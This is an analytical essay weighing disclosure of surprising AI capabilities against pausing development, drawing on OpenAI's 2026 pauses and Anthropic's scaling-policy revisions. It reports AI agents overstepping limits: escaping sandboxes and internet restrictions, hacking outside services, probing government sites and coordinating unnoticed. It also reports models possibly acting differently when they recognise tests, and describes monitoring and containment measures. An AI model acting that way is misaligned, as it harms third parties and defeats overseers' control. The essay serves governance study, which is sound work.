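# Whether disclosing surprising AI capabilities can substitute for pausing development

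## The question and its terms

Companies that train large AI models cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and they sometimes discover that it can do something dangerous. Researchers and policymakers disagree about what a company owes other people at that point. The dispute is mostly about whether it is enough for the company to tell others what it has found and carry on building, or whether it should stop work for a while.

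A developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models and decides whether to continue, slow or stop. Suppose one successfully trains its next model to be a better programmer. In security tests, the finished model finds unknown flaws in a popular operating system and writes working attacks on them. No earlier model could do this, and nobody at the company was trying for it. The developer can warn the makers of the operating system, a government, or everyone. It can hold back the release, keep its own staff off the model, or halt the training of the next one. It can also do some of both, or nothing. Something close to this happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes that model's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its broader skill with code.

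*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AI labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their agreement doesn't settle whether a company may continue development after telling the right people what it found.

### What makes a capability surprising

A surprising capability is a dangerous or potentially dangerous ability that a developer finds in a model but did not intend or predict. Training improves a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached) on a very broad range of tasks at once, including some the developer did not target. Testers examine the model after training and mostly find the abilities they think to look for.

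A capability is surprising if the developer did not know about it, and a model may have an ability long before anyone notices. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had been in wide use for several months before researchers discovered that it could reason through a problem step by step, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that the makers and users of a large model may be unaware of most of its capabilities, including harmful ones, until someone happens to supply the right input. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. This was more a gap in the safeguards than a new capability, but it too was discovered only after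 release.

Surprise also comes in degrees. OpenAI already had a capability threshold for cyberattacks, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. On August 7, 2026, it concluded that its upcoming Astra models may have reached the level it calls critical (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had therefore foreseen the kind of danger, but a developer in that position can still misjudge which model will reach the threshold and when. Such partial surprise is probably becoming the usual kind, because safety frameworks name the dangers to watch for, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

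### What a pause can stop

A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal use or release, and a report that a company has "paused" means little unless it specifies which. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has explained that a powerful model can do harm before release, whereas the danger from a car begins when a customer drives it, which is why crash tests suit cars. Thieves may steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), employees may misuse it, and a model working as an agent may pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly during training. Pausing only release addresses none of these risks. Pausing training still leaves existing weights on the company's servers, where they could be stolen unless security is strong.

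Alaga and Schuett propose a broad pause when a model fails its tests. The developer would stop training and fine-tuning that model and similar ones, deploy none of them, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and hold back related research so that others cannot quickly copy the result.

Real pauses have been narrower. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also slowed down because Astra showed signs of critical cyber skill. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer-facing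 products continued.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions on September 20. OpenAI was to resume only once it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Mythos Preview from general release but used it internally and worked on the next generation, according to its *System Card* (2026).

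Pauses also differ in who stops and what triggers them. OpenAI's were unilateral: its rivals did not have to stop. The weakness of a unilateral pause is clearest when a dangerous skill is a by-product of general improvements. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the dangers of Mythos Preview to general improvements that every other lab is also pursuing. A pause by one lab may therefore delay such dangers only until a competitor's model develops the same skills.

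In a coordinated pause, several developers stop together, whether by informal understanding, by contract, through a shared auditor or because the law requires it. States could also coordinate, but some limits they might agree on would not be pauses. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and concedes that development would continue under the cap because better data and algorithms would keep improving models.

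A conditional pause is one that a developer promises in advance to make if a test produces a certain result. It can apply to release without applying to training. For example, a policy from the developer Magic, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires certain safeguards before wide availability once the company's danger tests trigger, which is in effect a conditional pause on release. "Conditional" describes the trigger and "unilateral" or "coordinated" describes the participants, so the labels can be combined. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is both coordinated and conditional because a failed test at one company requires all of them to pause.

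### What a disclosure can be

Disclosure means telling someone outside the developer (the recipient) about a capability, in confidence or in public. It is valuable because developers know much more than outsiders about what safety problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this information never leaves the company. Without disclosure, nobody else can respond to a danger that only the developer has seen. But disclosure by itself changes only what other people know. The model remains just as capable, and the developer may not change its plans.

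Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish public documents from private periodic reports. The public documents include system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and tests. New rules in California, New York and the European Union require the private reports. Developers can also warn their competitors, and Alaga and Schuett list three ways to do it: by direct message, by public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor or regulator.

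Disclosing a capability publicly is not always better. Software researchers who find an unknown flaw usually keep it quiet until a fix exists, and METR explicitly draws on this practice to argue that responsible disclosure of a capability need not mean announcing it at once. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a related point about what to disclose. A company may have good reason to tell others that a new system could help criminals but withhold the methods that bring out its most dangerous behaviour.

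Timing matters at least as much as audience. A developer can disclose before it decides whether to continue, when recipients may still object, ask for a delay or set terms, or it can disclose after the decision is made. System cards typically appear with the model they describe, so they come after the decision to release it. Disclosure can also follow a decision to stop. OpenAI told a news outlet in early August 2026 that it was pausing some work and gave its full account on August 18. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the two-week pause had already taken place by then. Nobody outside OpenAI had a say in how long the pause lasted or what it covered, though a report that comes too late to affect one decision can still affect the next.

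### Responsible beforehand and responsible afterwards

A forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that a harm does not happen. The owner of an old tree that leans over a pavement has this responsibility while the tree stands. The duty concerns the outcome, so the owner may prop the tree up, cut it down or hire someone to deal with it, as long as nobody gets hurt.

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for a harm that has happened, such as a branch falling on a passer-by. These terms differ in meaning. An answerable owner has to explain what went wrong. The owner may have a good excuse, such as rot too deep for any inspection to find, and then they are not to blame, though a court might still make them pay. Backward-looking responsibility also doesn't always come from neglecting a duty to look ahead. A visitor who swung on the branch the day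 before was never in charge of the tree but still has something to answer for.

Ignorance is the excuse that matters most for surprising capabilities. Philosophers commonly assume that people cannot be responsible for what they cannot control, and van de Poel and Sand ask what happens to responsibility when a risk is unknown, or even unknowable, until harm occurs. A developer seems to be in that position if its model turns out to have a skill that no reasonable test would have revealed.

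Once testers write up a surprising capability, the developer knows about it, and whatever the developer does next it does knowingly. Even before then, ignorance is a weaker excuse than it looks. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* compares investing in a new frontier model to buying a mystery box, because the buyer can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but has little idea which ones. A company that regularly makes such investments can claim it did not foresee a particular capability, but it can hardly claim it did not expect surprises.

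### What "substitute" can mean

The claim that disclosure can substitute for a pause may be about risk, duty or blame, and people can easily shift from one to another mid-argument.

As a claim about risk, substitution means that disclosure lowers the chance and severity of harm by as much as the pause would have done. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer depends heavily on the recipient's legal authority and practical means to reduce the risk. In an invented example, the chance of a serious attack in the next six months is 10% if the developer releases its model on schedule and tells nobody. It is 4% if the developer holds the release back, because a rival may still release something similar. If the developer reports the flaws and releases anyway, the chance is 9% when the recipient does nothing useful and 3% when the recipient gets the flaws fixed. With a probability *p*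 that the recipient acts, disclosure leaves a risk of 9 − 6*p* per cent. That equals the 4% of the pause only when *p* is five in six, and at even odds the risk is still 6%. Doing both would presumably reduce risk more than either alone, so substitution is worth considering only because pausing has serious drawbacks.

As a claim about duty, saying that disclosure can substitute for a pause means that disclosure satisfies the same obligation a pause would. Whether it does depends on the obligation. If the developer's duty is to inform the people at risk, disclosure fulfils it and a silent pause does not. If the duty is to ensure that the harm does not happen, telling someone is a step towards fulfilling it. Disclosure can be the last step only if the duty has passed to the recipient, and receiving the message is not enough to transfer it.

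The claim about blame is that, if harm follows, disclosing a surprising capability and continuing development reduces a developer's blame as much as pausing would have. This claim is also ambiguous, because "blame" can mean either the blame people actually assign or the blame the developer deserves. Observers may blame a company less because it was open with them, or more because its own report proves it knew about the capability.

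The developer with the hacking model might operate under a law that requires only a report to a national cybersecurity agency within fifteen days. The company reports confidentially on the tenth day and releases the model on schedule. The agency has the authority to delay a release, but it has four engineers and a backlog, and nobody opens the report. A month later, criminals use the model to attack hospitals. The report did nothing to lower the risk, whereas holding the release until fixes were available for the flaws would have prevented this attack. The report did satisfy the legal duty, which a silent pause would have breached. The press blames the agency for ignoring the warning, and the developer's reputation fares about as well as if it had waited.

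If the agency instead reads the report on the day it arrives and gets the flaws fixed before the release, the risk falls as far as it would have under a pause. It may fall further, since the fixes also protect the hospitals against the next company's model. But the developer didn't know whether anyone would read the report. If it had a duty to make sure, it risked failing in that duty and was lucky. Newspapers may also pay little attention to the fixes and report that a company knew its model could break into hospitals and sold it anyway. The developer would then take more blame than if it had quietly waited.

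## What a pause does that disclosure may not

In the hospital example, the developer's report lowered the risk only if someone at the agency read it and acted. A pause immediately removes some danger, at least from the developer's own models, whatever anyone else does. It also keeps the danger from growing, gives the developer time to build safeguards, keeps options open where nobody could undo the harm, and shows that the developer means its warning. Disclosure can achieve some of this too, but nearly always by prompting someone else to act.

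### Keeping the danger from growing

Pausing deployment keeps a capability from reaching more people, and pausing training keeps it from growing stronger. In both cases the existing weights stay on the company's servers, so a pause does more to prevent new danger than to reduce danger that already exists.

Disclosure does not stop anything by itself, but the people who receive it can act on it. A regulator with the legal power can order the developer to stop, which leads to a pause, though a later one. The people who run the threatened systems can instead make them harder to attack. As in the hospital example, this also protects the systems against rivals' models, which no company can achieve by stopping on its own.

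OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that cyber defenders now have a possibly temporary advantage, and that developers should give them advanced AI while it lasts. If that is right, it is a reason not to pause everything, because a pause that keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers wastes part of the advantage. Developers can avoid this by withholding the model from the public while giving defenders access, but only where defenders can fix a weakness before attackers exploit it. Software makers can patch a flaw in days, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly.

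### Time for safeguards

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies tend to include a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a version of this commitment. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The reasoning is that training can produce capabilities before engineers finish the safeguards for them, so a pause holds back further capabilities until the safeguards catch up.

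Disclosure can bring in outside testers, who may find flaws that the company's own staff missed, and it lets those who receive the disclosure work on their own defences. But it does not stop the company from running or improving the model while they do this work.

However, a developer may be able to build some safeguards without pausing, so only the additional ones built during a pause count as its benefits. A complete stop can even delay safety work, because engineers need a running model to test whether monitoring works. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going in August 2026 partly to check its safeguards, and it moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first.

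### Keeping options open

Economists say that waiting has option value when it lets people learn something before taking an irreversible step. For illustration, suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model is safe to release. Releasing a safe model would bring the world 10 units of benefit, and releasing a dangerous one would do 70 units of harm. The expected value of releasing now is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70 = 2. If three more months of testing would show whether the model is safe, and the delay would lose 2 units of value, the developer can wait and release the model only if it is safe. The expected value of waiting is then 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

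If the company could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to reduce the loss from 70 to 10, releasing now would be worth 9 − 1 = 8, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied or undo a week of disruption at a hospital after an attack. The case for pausing is strongest for irreversible harms like these.

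The gain in the example comes entirely from learning, which disclosure can speed up. Outside researchers who hear about the capability may discover in one month what would have taken the developer three, or find something the developer would have missed. But they can't prevent the developer from taking an irreversible step while they work. If the developer has already released the weights, the researchers can only establish how bad that mistake was. Disclosure can also be irreversible itself, since nobody can unpublish a method for eliciting a dangerous capability.

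### A warning that costs something

A company that announces a dangerous capability is also announcing a powerful product, so outsiders cannot easily tell an honest warning from an advertisement. A company that pauses gives up revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals, so it would have less reason to pause if it didn't believe its own warning.

Some disclosures also harm the company that makes them. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. That disclosure seems to have little promotional value, and admitting a failure invites lawsuits and bad press. But a report of a surprising capability can easily amount to saying that a model is extraordinarily good at something, which does the company much less harm.

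### A simple model

How these effects compare depends on quantities nobody has measured. A toy model, made for this report with invented numbers, at least shows which quantities matter.

Let *T* be the number of months under consideration and *h* the expected harm per month (the chance of harm times its size) if nobody does anything. Suppose first that the developer discloses and continues. The recipient acts with probability *q*, takes *L* months to do so, and removes a share *e* of the harm in the months that remain. The expected harm is

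*h*[*T* − *qe*(*T* − *L*)].

Now suppose the developer pauses for *D* months instead and tells nobody. During the pause, rivals' models cause a share *r* of the harm that the developer's model would have caused. Afterwards, the safeguards built in the meantime remove a share *s* of the monthly harm. The expected harm is

*h*[*rD* + (1 − *s*)(*T* − *D*)].

Over a year with *h* = 1, doing nothing leads to 12 units of harm. If the recipient is slow and not very likely to act (*L* = 6, *q* = 0.3, *e* = 0.5), disclosure leaves 12 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 = 11.1 units. A three-month pause with *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2 leaves 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.7 units. The pause leaves 2.4 fewer units of harm than disclosure in this example, but other assumptions reverse the result.

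| Assumptions | Disclose and continue | Pause for three months |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| Rivals replace all the harm and the pause yields no safeguards (*r* = 1, *s* = 0) | 11.1 | 12 |
| The recipient is quick, effective and likely to act (*q* = *e* = 0.9, *L* = 1) | 3.09 | 8.7 |
| Rivals replace all the harm but the safeguards work (*r* = 1, *s* = 0.2) | 11.1 | 10.2 |

In the first row, the pause prevents 3.3 units of harm, 1.5 by stopping development and 1.8 through the safeguards. For disclosure to match that with *q* still at 0.3, the recipient would have to remove all the later harm within a month. A more reliable recipient could match the pause while being slower and less thorough. Disclosure is therefore a good substitute for a pause only when someone capable is already waiting for the report.

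The last row shows that a pause can beat disclosure even if rivals fill the gap completely, as long as the developer uses the time well. This result slightly overstates the benefit of pausing. The model applies *s* to all the harm after the pause, but the developer's safeguards do nothing about rivals' models if those are equally dangerous by then, so *s* is probably low when *r* is high.

The model also omits the drawbacks of pausing, both the developer's lost income and the benefits that users go without. It treats *s* as fixed, so a one-day pause would produce the same safeguards as a three-month one, and it assumes that a developer who continues adds no new safeguards. It holds *h* constant although models keep improving. Adding up expected harm also hides the difference between many small losses that people recover from and one that they don't.

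It also treats pausing and disclosure as exclusive, but a developer can do both. If the developer reports the finding on the first day of its pause, and the recipient later removes the same share of the remaining harm, the total falls from 8.7 to about 8.0.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI used both disclosure and a pause in 2026. Fortune describes its August pause as the first time the company had stopped parts of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its cyber skills.

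The pause resulted from both the July break-ins and early tests of Astra, a model that had no part in them. After those tests, OpenAI could not rule out the critical level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident, although the incident had made them more urgent. The pause was therefore partly a conditional one, as OpenAI's own policy had promised, and partly a response to an accident.

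The "two-week pause" was several stops of different lengths. Right after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The two weeks applied only to reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. When the company published its account on August 18, the largest planned run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other jobs that did not yet meet the new security standard.

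OpenAI used the time mainly to rebuild the environments where it trains and tests models. Engineers isolated model-written programs more strictly, cut riskier work off from the internet, and removed shared services that a model might exploit. They also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which the more capable models use tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If it reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

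The cost of the pause is uncertain. OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate doesn't cover the pause. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the company will keep paying after the pause ends.

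The delay to Astra was short. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. The rollout began within days, Fortune (2026) reported. About a month passed between the first public warning and the release.

Disclosure came more slowly than the pause. In mid-August OpenAI still had not given the public a full technical account of the July incident, and Fortune's reporter concluded that without one it was difficult to say whether the new safeguards were adequate. OpenAI published its report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also wrote reports. The pause had given OpenAI time to build safeguards, but outsiders needed disclosure to judge them.

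The second pause followed the agent's escape from its internet restrictions on September 20 and lasted until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers the company's safeguards from training to release, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of it, gives the timeline of the response. The monitoring system detected the escape within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

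Sources differ on when the pause began. 日本時事新聞 reports that it started on September 20, the day of the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also overstepped their instructions on government websites. Either way, the public heard about the pause five days after the incident.

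Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, because ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). OpenAI's engineers added blocks at two independent layers. The company also decided never to restart the affected training run, because the agent had attempted this sort of escape even though the run's reward system already penalised it. OpenAI planned a fresh run with more work on alignment instead.

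During the pause, OpenAI also argued more generally, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. On the same day, it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

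OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without internet access and gave its account of the resumption on October 23. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, so outsiders were still finding weaknesses that OpenAI had to deal with after the pause ended. The company has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞. That should make the next pause quicker to start, though people still have to decide to give the order.

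Pauses this short can't have prevented much harm just by stopping development. In the toy model, with *r* at 0.5, a two-week pause avoids a quarter of a unit of harm out of 12. Nearly all the value has to come from the safeguards, whose record is mixed. Detection seems to have improved much more than containment. Containment failed again about a month after OpenAI described its August improvements. But agents had coordinated for months without the staff knowing before the July incident, whereas in September the alarm went off in 15 minutes.

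It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to stop to make these improvements. It probably did for some of them, since the work still on hold in August could not meet the new standard until engineers had moved it. But it seems a company could write the monitoring software while training continued.

### Whether rivals fill the gap

Critics of unilateral pauses object that stopping mainly changes who builds the dangerous model. In the toy model, this is the claim that *r* is close to 1. OpenAI acknowledges that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In August its closest competitor, Anthropic, said that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally earlier in the year.

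The objection is stronger if *r* is greater than 1, meaning that more harm occurs during the pause than would have occurred without it. This may happen if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes over its customers. With *r* = 1.5 and the other numbers from the first row of the table, the pause leaves 11.7 units, which is worse than disclosing and continuing, even though the safeguards work.

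How high *r* is depends on the kind of harm. Criminals who can't use one company's model to write an attack will try another's, so replacement is easy once several models have the skill. But if OpenAI stops running a model in a poorly contained research system, no competitor's model will escape from that system instead. Competitors have had escapes too, but presumably most of those would have happened whether or not OpenAI paused. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause to repair containment, which is mostly what OpenAI's pauses were. It is much stronger against holding back a release for many months when rivals are about to reach the same skill.

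A pause may also change how rivals behave. By late September, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. This looks like a response to a competitor's pause, but Anthropic's own models had also got out of test environments, which may have been its only reason. Coordinated pausing would lower *r* deliberately. OpenAI now favours moving in this direction and has promised to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

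### Whether others believe the alarm

A pause might also change what governments and competitors do, though people disagree about how. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) think a developer's pause could prompt others to act. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, expects people to see it as crying wolf.

A company that gives up money by pausing development may give officials a reason to look at its evidence, and perhaps political cover for acting on it. But if the attack it feared never comes, outsiders can't tell whether the pause prevented it or whether there was never any danger, and they may discount the next warning.

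Events after OpenAI's August pause offer some support to both sides. At a staff meeting, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, and by late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. That month, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown.

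Some of the press was unconvinced as well. Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mocked the company in its headline and reported that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A reader could easily wonder whether OpenAI was slowing down out of caution or necessity. The article doesn't show that the shortage caused the pauses, but the doubt alone weakens the signal. A sacrifice persuades people only if they can see how large it is and rule out a more convenient reason for it, and OpenAI never said how much its pauses cost.

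None of this settles the dispute, because officials who became more worried in September may have been reacting to former researchers' warnings, employee resignations, or news of the break-ins. OpenAI's pause was also easy to believe, since the public already knew that its models had attacked real companies. Karnofsky's worry applies more strongly when a developer pauses over a capability that has not yet hurt anyone, as is usually the case when a company has just found a surprising one.

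The toy model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose again that the developer pauses and reports on the same day. If the pause makes the recipient take the report seriously, so that *q* doubles to 0.6, the total harm is about 7.3 units. If the pause looks like a false alarm and *q* drops to 0.1, the total is about 8.5. The difference is modest, and with these numbers even a disbelieved pause leads to less harm than disclosure without a pause. The greater harm from an apparent false alarm would be that people take later warnings less seriously. OpenAI has said that it expects to "hit pause" again, so its next few pauses will show whether people come to treat them as routine maintenance, a reason to act, or noise.

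## How a surprising capability gets reported

A company can pause or warn others about a capability only after someone there notices it and is willing to write it down. Staff have to get the model to show the capability, compare it with the relevant threshold, decide whether to declare the threshold crossed, and choose what to disclose and to whom. A mistake or a convenient judgement at any step can leave outsiders with nothing to act on. Anthropic's case is unusually easy to follow because the company has published every version of its safety policy since 2023. In 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause and promised fuller reports instead.

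### From a test result to a report

Testers use the word "elicitation" for drawing out a model's abilities. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or a little more training, so weak elicitation can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals. They therefore had to test versions without the usual safety training, and to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. The policy generally required a full round of tests only after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of other improvements, so a skill that emerged between rounds could go unnoticed for a while.

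Anthropic had not always tested its models this thoroughly. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic 2026, version history). The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. But researchers had been late to discover step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3, so testers already had good reason to know that leaving it out could matter. Newer models may also be harder to test because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

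Testers need something to compare their results with. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks only as a danger to keep assessing, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.0 covers them. When Mythos Preview proved to be very good at hacking, the policy therefore had no preset level for the model to cross. Anthropic still withheld it from general release, so a missing threshold doesn't prevent caution. But without a threshold, nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what it would do, or held it to a promise. Surprising capabilities are especially likely to lack thresholds, since people write them for the dangers they expect.

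Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. Unless tests showed that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. In practice, deciding what counted as "far enough" took considerable judgement. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

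Finally, the company decides whom to tell, when, and how to word the report. Even an accurate report can fail to convince readers if it leaves out the evidence they need. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than the baseline safeguards. That promise is not among the governance commitments in version 3.0 or later versions, although some laws now require developers to report to governments.

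### The zone of ambiguity

Deciding is hardest when test results are worrying but inconclusive. In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models had begun passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that a given model posed little risk. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence of high risk either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide someone through making a weapon.

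An example with invented numbers shows how a test can lose its value in this way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could really help an amateur make a biological weapon. A model that could do so passes a quick knowledge test 99% of the time. One that could not still passes 80% of the time, because it was trained on the same textbooks. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1%, which is very reassuring. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 24%, so a pass gives the company almost no new information.

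Slower experiments might settle the matter, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous.

Despite the ambiguity, Anthropic brought in stricter safeguards for its own models as a precaution in May 2025. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and a company that is itself unsure has a weak case. Ambiguity is as much a problem for disclosure as for pausing, because the recipient of an ambiguous report has the same trouble deciding what to do, usually with less information than the people who wrote it.

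### How Anthropic exchanged its pause commitment for reports

The idea that a developer might sometimes warn people and keep going is as old as responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers commit in advance to stop improving their models if dangerous capabilities exceeded what their protections could handle. METR, then called ARC Evals, suggested an exception because careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. A developer might keep scaling if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high, but only after exhausting other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive campaigning for regulation.

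A developer that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using it, that its scaling was no longer safe, and that the catastrophic risk was immediate and came partly from its own systems. It would also keep working with governments on limits that applied to every developer, including itself. A company would find this announcement very uncomfortable, presumably by design. METR did not offer the clause as an equal alternative to stopping. In October 2023 it edited the page after readers worried that the page might seem to treat conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable, worldwide pause.

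Anthropic published its own policy a week before METR's page appeared. The policy focused on catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). The company later summarized it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Under version 2.2, each threshold required an AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model needed level 3 and Anthropic could not provide it at once, the company would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also monitor the next model during training. If that model was at least as capable as the one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would pause training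 until it had put the security in place and established that it was enough.

An escape clause in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to a danger that already existed. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. These terms were less demanding than METR's, because Anthropic did not have to exhaust the alternatives first, and because a company can more easily admit that AI in general is dangerous than announce that its own scaling is no longer safe.

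Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its announcement gave three main reasons: ambiguity about the risks had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

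Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That seems right, and retreating openly from a commitment is better than quietly making it meaningless. But Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels where a pause would have been most expensive, so the old commitment was never tested at those levels.

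In place of that commitment, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. A risk report describes how a company's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence from tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic's case for continuing depends on other developers' models posing dangers anyway, it must compare itself with competitors and describe its efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee Anthropic, must then explicitly approve the report. This is the remaining provision most similar to METR's clause, though it doesn't involve declaring that scaling has become unsafe.

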